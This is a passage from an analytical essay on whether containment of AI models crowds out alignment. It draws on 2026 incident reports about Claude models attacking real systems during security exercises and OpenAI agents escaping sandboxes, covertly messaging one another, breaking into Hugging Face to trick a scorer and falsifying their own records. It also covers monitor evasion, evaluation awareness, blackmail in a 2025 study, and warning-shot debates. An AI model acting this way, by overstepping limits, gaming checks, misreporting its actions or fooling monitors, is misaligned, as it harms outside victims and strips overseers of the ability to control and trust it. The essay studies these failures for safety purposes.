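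This means the factors can't safely be treated as independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's model is good at hiding, whether or not it is misaligned. Finding no sign of misalignment then lowers the chance of severe misalignment from 10% to about 2.4%, and in roughly four-fifths of the remaining cases the model is good at hiding. If the company would stop a misaligned model 90% of the time when it is bad at hiding but only 10% when it is good, the chance of severe misalignment that nobody stops is about 1.8%. Treating detection and prevention as independent would give about 0.6%. Both protections are more likely to fail when the model is good at hiding, so they share a weakness, as do the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai examined.

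Some of Anthropic's evidence depends less directly on the claim. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour wasn't subtle. Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. It also believes its alignment tests are robust to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. thezvi is more sceptical and thinks evaluation awareness would undermine the tests much more if a model were dangerously misaligned.

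Anthropic is least confident about handling severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It rates successful prevention in that case as only "somewhat likely" and relies mainly on the case being very improbable. Even "somewhat likely" is too optimistic according to thezvi, because detection would already have failed if such widespread misalignment had gone unnoticed. This is a strong objection to relying on monitoring. Containment could still help, since access restrictions can work without anyone detecting the misalignment, but according to thezvi, Anthropic mostly assumes that its models could escape from its sandboxes.

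The monitoring has gaps. Automated systems read much of the work agents do inside Anthropic, usually afterwards, and researchers examine about 50 flagged records a week. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine ones. Anthropic says some agent work goes unmonitored in ways a sufficiently aware model could predict. Anthropic also discovered that some of its tests had given models internet access only when it went back through the records, which makes thezvi doubt that it would catch subtler problems.

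Anthropic's argument therefore rests mainly on its models' limited ability to hide, a limit the company didn't impose. Anthropic can strengthen a sandbox or hire more people to read logs, but its models may become better at hiding as a side effect of becoming more capable. The argument would then weaken even if the models' dispositions and Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

### How Anthropic's case and ratings changed

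Earlier reports argued differently. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Two reports that Anthropic published in February 2026 put evidence about models' dispositions first. The *Risk Report* began with what the company expected from its experience with earlier models and its training methods, then gave its alignment assessment. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same order and only then discussed the model's inability to undermine the assessment.

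In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Mythos Preview devoted separate sections to opaque reasoning, secret keeping and "careful and decisive action". By August, Anthropic opened its case with the claim that covert capabilities were absent. The order of claims doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave to each, and the claim about covert capabilities had been part of its case from the start. But the argument that a model is unreliable on long tasks is weaker when the company uses that model heavily as an agent. As models become more reliable, the case for low risk has to depend more on their inability to act covertly, unless Anthropic finds better evidence about their dispositions.

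The risk rating changed more slowly than the argument. It was "very low" in February, and in April Anthropic kept that rating for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for previous models and that it needed to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. The system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model and its tests, at first listed the risk as "low" in its summary. Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the card.

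In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also covered the change. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but it had become less certain. This gives some support to the worry that containment removes evidence that would alarm people, since visible incidents led Anthropic to raise a rating that its formal argument alone would have left unchanged.

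The size of the change is hard to judge. The ratings don't correspond to stated probabilities, and thezvi, who was inclined to call the risk "medium", thinks choosing a rating is partly a matter of impression.

### A model for internal use only

Model 2 was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that employees used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic asked its models to find the underlying cause of research problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most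 concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

Anthropic gave a routine reason for keeping Model 2 internal, rather than citing danger. It told Axios that it regularly trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. thezvi thinks the model may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may fear helping its competitors or causing harm, but this is speculation.

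The case of Model 2 shows more about what happens before a company knows a new model well. Anthropic reviews its models before using them widely inside the company, but much more briefly than before a public release. The internal review consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model saved during training. Anthropic first limited its use of Model 2 to parts of the company that had better controls.

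Anthropic started using a powerful model before it had much evidence about that exact model's dispositions, and it relied on containment in the meantime. This could be a good way to learn about those dispositions, as the early writers on boxing hoped, if a bad result would stop the wider rollout. But a model is harder to stop using once employees depend on it. thezvi welcomed the early review but suggested that the main one should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which may be when the danger is greatest.

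### Better alignment and higher risk

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as its best aligned so far but thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and trips to more remote places.

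Suppose an experienced mountain guide is half as likely as a novice to have an accident on any given climb, but leads climbs that are three times as dangerous. The experienced guide's clients then face one and a half times the risk. Similarly, a model that misbehaves less often can cause more harm if people give it longer tasks and more important systems to work on, or if each instance of misbehaviour is more effective.

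Calling Mythos Preview "best aligned" was also a relative judgment. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they were doing. Anthropic used the model heavily anyway, because it didn't believe these faults significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

The comparison with guides only partly supports the idea that better alignment leads to bolder use. Clients hire an experienced guide for harder climbs because of the guide's skill. The guide's caution may matter too, since few people would follow a skilled but reckless guide. But Anthropic doesn't say it gave Mythos Preview more freedom because the model was better aligned. Much of the extra risk comes from the model's greater ability, which would have made it more useful and more dangerous even if its dispositions had stayed the same.

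Google DeepMind's rules are clearer evidence, because they allow the company to weaken its other safeguards when misalignment looks unlikely. It could therefore respond to alignment as a driver might respond to a seat belt, by being less careful. Trammell's model also predicts this response, because it treats all safety work alike. Risk compensation is therefore not limited to containment, and a company that spent its whole safety budget on alignment might still take more risks.

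A company that relaxes its sandbox because it trusts the agent will face the full consequences if it has misjudged the agent's dispositions. Relying on the sandbox instead protects the company from the consequences of that mistake for as long as the sandbox holds.

### How developers divide their effort

Rules that let developers rely on containment instead of alignment make it possible for containment to crowd out alignment work, but they don't show that this happens. Showing that would require evidence about how developers spend their money and their researchers' time.

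OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. For tasks that needed $10 million of computing, monitoring would add about $2 million. OpenAI's announcement has no comparable figure for alignment research, and the estimate doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. But monitoring is expensive enough for alignment to have commercial value. If evidence about a model's dispositions allowed OpenAI to monitor half as much, it could save about $1 million on the same tasks.

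OpenAI's response to its problems in the summer of 2026 is evidence against the idea that containment crowds out alignment work. The company tightened its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring, and at the same time applied its main alignment techniques to more stages of training. When it moved work into more secure computing environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. Containment, monitoring and alignment work all seem to have grown together, with what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its other frontier research.

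However, OpenAI did this after its containment had failed. The worry about crowding out concerns developers whose containment seems to be working, who would have less reason to slow down or ask for more evidence of alignment. Neither the cost of monitoring nor one company's response to an emergency is enough to show whether containment crowds out alignment work. Better evidence would be several years of staff numbers and computing budgets for containment and alignment at the same developer, including a long period without a serious incident.

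## Tests of what a contained model reveals about its dispositions

A developer that doesn't know how a new agent is disposed to behave can watch it in a sandbox. If the agent misbehaves, the developer learns something important with little harm done. If it behaves well, that is only weak evidence of alignment unless the test would probably have exposed a misaligned agent. The same applies to Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment in its models.

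Suppose that 20% of new models are misaligned and that aligned models never misbehave in a sandbox test. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are aligned and 200 aren't. If misaligned models misbehave in the test 90% of the time, 20 of the 200 pass, along with all 800 aligned ones. A model that passes then has a 20 in 820 chance of being misaligned, or about 2%. If misaligned models misbehave in the test only 10% of the time, 180 pass, and the chance is 180 in 980, or about 18%, barely below the 20% before the test.

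Repeating a test helps if a misaligned model has a new, independent chance of misbehaving each time. If that chance is 10%, ten clean tests lower the probability that the model is misaligned from 20% to about 8%. But suppose instead that one in ten misaligned models always misbehaves in a sandbox and the other nine never do, perhaps because they detect the sandbox or because nothing in it would trigger misbehaviour. One clean test then lowers the probability to 18%, and a thousand more don't change it, because the first test would already have exposed any model that misbehaves in a sandbox.

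A model may also pass a test because misbehaving was too difficult. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models simulated hacking exercises in which they could also attack people unconnected to the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but difficulty seems to have held it back, since its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs respectively, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may partly explain the increase.

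In April, the same institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. How reassuring this result is depends on how often the tests would have exposed a model willing to sabotage research, which is difficult to measure without such a model to test.

### What a sandbox makes it possible to test

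Some tests would be too dangerous to run outside containment. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install.) To see what Astra would attempt, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Another AI invented the responses of every system Astra contacted, so nothing Astra did could affect anyone. Astra attempted these attacks in 32% of 300 runs, which on the real internet would have meant almost 100 attempts to attack strangers.

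The simulation also let the researchers read what Astra wrote as it decided. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that the model often considered what the exercise allowed and attacked anyway, sometimes after classifying an attack on an outsider as permitted. A company that learned this before release could retrain the model, restrict it or delay its release, but without a safe place to run the test, it would find out only after the model had attacked someone.

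However, complete isolation made the results harder to interpret. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how closely its behaviour matches what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the limits of its task. Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave models real internet access in such tests. That was more realistic, but AISI stopped because real people became targets.

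### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which isolation failed and Claude models got into real systems during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open.

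Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August it found a fourth, from January, in relevant records that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

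In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into a stranger's system, after accidentally making its target unreachable.

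In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

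To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its steps. The model could tell that the evidence pointed to the real internet, but it rarely concluded this when it had a task to finish.

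### What changed the models' behaviour

Anthropic also edited what the model had seen and reran the incidents from chosen moments, a method it calls resampling. If a model attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, good evidence that things are real should stop it. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | What Anthropic added | How often the model acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
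| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
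| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The signs of reality raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to about 88%, but it then carried on as before. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Telling the model again that the company was real made no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission did.

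The timing of reminders also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. A short sandbox test could easily miss this effect because the instructions would still be recent, whereas the four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

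A single good outcome can give a misleading picture of a model's disposition. The research model noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped attacking it. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of its target going down. So whether the model looked cautious or dangerous could depend on whether the test offered a way to quit.

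In resampling, the edited records don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and the model starts after it has already done questionable things. Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises in which models started from the beginning and could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

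The exact rates mean less than the large difference between the models, because the AI running the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both sets of tests found Mythos 5 to be much the worst of the three, but they give very different impressions of how safe its successors are. The results differ partly because Anthropic also counted earlier steps, such as creating a fake identity.

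Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that summer, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attack in ten independent runs of the altered model is less than 1%. The ordinary models' clean record on that test is therefore fairly convincing, at least for the kind of misalignment that reward hacking produces. A developer can run this sort of check only with good containment.

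### Whether working isolation would have hidden the problem

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. In that case, Anthropic wouldn't have had the incidents as evidence of the misalignment its audit missed. These statements don't establish whether it would have discovered the problem in some other way.

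Anthropic probably wouldn't have done so soon. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it hadn't been closely tracking biased reasoning. Its after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor, too, was persuaded by the model's claim to be in a simulation, and it flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. In a properly isolated exercise, the claim would have been true, which would have given any reviewer even less reason to worry.

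However, the disposition could also be seen inside containment. Anthropic had already reported milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, and it later found mild biased reasoning in a few percent of training episodes. When it designed a simulated exercise to provoke the behaviour, the behaviour appeared most of the time. The escapes also didn't guarantee that anyone would notice. The January incident involved a real break-in, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

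Working isolation would therefore probably have delayed the discovery, perhaps by a long time, but not made it impossible. Anthropic searched 481 million records after it had found real victims, and it seems very unlikely that a company would do that because a model had tried to reach systems it was blocked from during a security exercise. If this is right, containment affects what a developer learns mainly by changing how thoroughly the developer investigates.

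An earlier decision at Anthropic shows the risk of relying on tests that aren't sensitive enough. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second did not, and its training also discouraged it from asking users unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

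Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the extra alignment training was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic dropped the training because tests showed little benefit and users clearly preferred the model without it, not because of containment. But a developer whose containment prevents every incident depends entirely on such tests to learn when alignment needs more work.

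### The UK replay study

UK AISI had its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so the sandbox had not failed.

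UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's replay of that case, published in October. Järviniemi and colleagues started the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work so it can continue. The researchers added up to 16 statements or clues to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated responses. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

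With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement always made Mythos 5 abandon its original plan. The most likely explanation is that the information appeared in different places. Anthropic put its statement in the latest response the model saw and reran a few turns, while AISI put its edits in a summary of past work and let the model run for much longer. That would fit the momentum Anthropic found when its reminders were a few steps old. If so, a warning at the start of a long task would protect less than the model's answers to questions about it suggest.

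Järviniemi and colleagues also saw other models continue attacking while saying, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person. This happened in six of the seven models they compared, all but the recent Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three, all from Anthropic.

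The researchers also compiled 15 bad arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every bad argument the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

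The study gives the company with the coding agent a reason not to use interviews as a test of disposition. An agent can correctly say what it should do and then do something else, even if it had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Why suspecting a test can raise or lower misbehaviour

Evaluation awareness would be easier to correct for if it always made models behave better. Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment found an effect in that direction. The company gave models control of a fictional firm's email, where they learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 6.5% when it wrote that this was a test. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running simulations to look for such behaviour in models from six developers.

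The 2025 comparison only sorted runs by what the model had written, so it couldn't show that the suspicion caused the good behaviour. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found evidence that recognising an alignment test causes models to take fewer covert actions.

Anthropic's 2026 hacking exercises showed the opposite pattern. Every run in which a model did serious harm included a claim that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors.

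Järviniemi and colleagues explain this by separating two suspicions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt and act more boldly than it would in reality, while a model that thinks its alignment is being tested may act more carefully. The kind of task probably affects which suspicion matters more. Blackmailing an executive is obviously wrong, so a model that spots the test has a reason to refrain. In a hacking exercise, the assignment is to break into systems, so a target that the model believes is simulated looks like part of the assignment.

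The two effects can make an unchanged disposition look like progress. Suppose that a model causes harm in 40% of runs when it thinks its surroundings are fake, 20% when it thinks they are real, and 2% when it suspects a test of its conduct. An older version thinks the surroundings are fake in 30% of test runs and real in the rest, so testers measure a rate of 26%. A newer version suspects a test of its conduct in 60% of runs and thinks the surroundings are fake in 10% and real in 30%. Testers now measure about 11%, although both versions would do harm in 20% of real tasks that they recognised as real. (These numbers are invented.)

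Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's exercises. Its successors misbehaved much less but raised the possibility far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic has some evidence that alignment training helped, including its comparison of versions of Mythos 5, but most of that evidence comes from simulations too.

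It is also unclear whether a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real or claims this to excuse what it was going to do anyway. The resampling experiments support a different answer for each model. Contrary evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, which suggests that its claim was at least partly an excuse. The research model always backed off when Anthropic added to its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when Anthropic added that it was not, so its stated belief seems to have affected its behavior. But that belief was biased, since fresh copies of the model judged the situation real from the same evidence about twice as often.

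A model's answer can also depend on who will read it. After the incident, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and asked whether it might be causing real harm. The model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see.

All this makes both good and bad results in a sandbox weaker evidence of a model's alignment. In the opening example, aligned models never misbehaved in the sandbox. Suppose instead that 5% of them do, because they correctly detect that nothing is at stake. If misaligned models misbehave 90% of the time, a model that misbehaves has an 82% chance of being misaligned. If they misbehave only 10% of the time, the chance is 33%, which is higher than the original 20% but far from proof.

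A manager who wants to release a model could use that uncertainty to dismiss a bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Models sometimes say this during real work, and OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal agent traffic. At the same rate, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a week would have about 76 in which an agent doubted that its surroundings were real, and some of those might involve real customers' data.

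## The containment failures of 2026 and the response to them

A developer can learn a lot about its model from misbehaviour in a sandbox, but outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks this could make good containment dangerous. In March 2025, he argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (Kulveit, 2025) that control would prevent the moderate incidents that might otherwise push the public and governments to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and got into another company's systems. The response partly tests his argument.

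### The argument about warning shots

Kulveit thinks control hardly matters if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, he expects control to prevent moderate warning shots, leaving mostly incidents too small to prompt action and unstoppable catastrophes. He argues that a weak AI that tried to seize power would usually fail even without control, because the world already has many ways of resisting a takeover by any single agent. In his view, control therefore mostly stops attempts that the rest of society would have stopped, and people miss the fright those attempts would have caused.

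He doesn't expect the same effect from an attempt that a company stops on its own premises. The company would have strong reasons to play it down, and he imagines it issuing a vague announcement that its safety systems had worked as designed. He compares this with aviation, where the causes of accidents were often known but governments took effective action only after people had died.

Kulveit also thinks control probably takes some resources from alignment, but he doesn't consider that the main effect. His argument would still apply to a company that doubled its alignment budget, because if the company contained every incident, outsiders would have less reason to demand anything more.

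In the discussion under his essay, he compared control to a dam that can hold back the floods expected every one, five and ten years, but is too small for a 50-year flood and might even burst and make it worse. Because people feel safe behind the dam, they build houses close to the river, which is known as the levee effect. The comparison fits only part of his argument, since it concerns people becoming bolder, while the essay is mainly about what they don't learn. He made an exception for boxes based on formal methods or theory, which he thought were more likely to keep working on stronger AI.

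Ryan Greenblatt, the control researcher, replied that the concern was real but probably didn't make control harmful overall. He thought looking for misbehaviour would produce more useful evidence than not looking. An AI seeking power would do best to run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage the company's work, manipulate people, or escape once it had a good chance of succeeding. He thought only an escape was likely to cause much more alarm if the company caught it late rather than early. The public would never see the others, so a company that wasn't looking would probably find nothing. He also didn't expect public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it was too late for them to help.

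Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. If a company's safety team catches a model sabotaging the company, the team knows something the public doesn't, and he doubted that the company would do anything as drastic as shutting down.

Another participant objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit said he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots. The critic replied that declining to prevent them was bad enough, like refusing to protect the houses already beside a river because other people might later build more. The critic accepted that preventing a catastrophe could be wrong if it made extinction more likely, but thought people should be very reluctant to reason this way, partly because it is easy to fool oneself.

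This is a good reason not to leave a sandbox weak on purpose, but it doesn't make Kulveit's prediction false. Someone who believed the prediction could publish contained incidents in full instead of letting harmful ones happen.

The disagreement leads to different expectations about events like those of 2026.

| Question | Kulveit | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause public accidents while it is still fairly weak? | Yes, of many sizes | Unlikely |
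| Will people respond more strongly to harm in public than to an attempt caught inside a company? | Yes, much more strongly | Perhaps for escapes, but hardly for anything else |
| Where will useful evidence of misalignment come from? | Mostly from problems outside the company | Mostly from developers looking for it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked on separate tasks and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other through a service their sandboxes shared, and they also used it to reach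 the internet.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with Greenblatt. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained some private data.

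Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR concluded that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. They wrongly believed, though, that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

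Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they were usually trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

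In his 2025 dispute with Kulveit, Greenblatt expected an AI with a sensible plan for gaining power to avoid doing obvious damage while it was weak. He then asked whether Kulveit was thinking of AIs that cause damage without any such plan, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Greenblatt may still be right about AIs that plan to gain power, but he seems to have underestimated how soon AI would cause a serious public accident, even if nobody died.

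The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigation did not cover the company's safeguards. One commenter on the *Brief independent investigation* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for allowing an independent investigation. METR considered the access a good precedent but has since urged deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

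### What OpenAI did before anyone else was harmed

Some of the best evidence for Kulveit's argument comes from the weeks before the break-in. The agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. An OpenAI team noticed the messages late that month, along with some forbidden internet access, but the company didn't stop the training.

In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation, closed one of the routes that agents had used to gain extra privileges, and rebuilt the service. The company then restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

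OpenAI therefore repaired the service when only its own systems had suffered, but paused some of its training once another company's had too. This is close to what Kulveit predicted, but the two cases differ in other ways. The later conduct was more serious, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI might have responded more strongly if they had known, so its failure was partly one of communication.

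Greenblatt could also cite these weeks as evidence. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Better monitoring would have spared Hugging Face and still given OpenAI evidence of the misbehaviour, though people outside OpenAI might not have heard about it.

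### How the incidents became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July and that it connected them to the break-in the next day. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either account, Hugging Face went public before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret.

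Other incidents became public because developers or testers reported on themselves. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute investigated and published its own case. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes another six that OpenAI disclosed in September. These disclosures count against the idea that companies will hide whatever they can. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the break-in by then, and it may have disclosed less without that scrutiny.

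Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and no court has yet ruled on the allegation, but Kulveit would expect this pattern of partial disclosure.

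The tone of OpenAI's statements also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "very obviously a PR announcement first". By late August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and acknowledging that its models had been misaligned. Kulveit's prediction about reassuring language fits the headline but not the later statement. However, the prediction was about attempts that a company had stopped, and in this case there was a victim who could contradict an overly reassuring account.

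### Pressure from staff, the public and governments

People inside the industry took the incident seriously. A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of several leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to pace progress so that society had time to adjust (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people would get.

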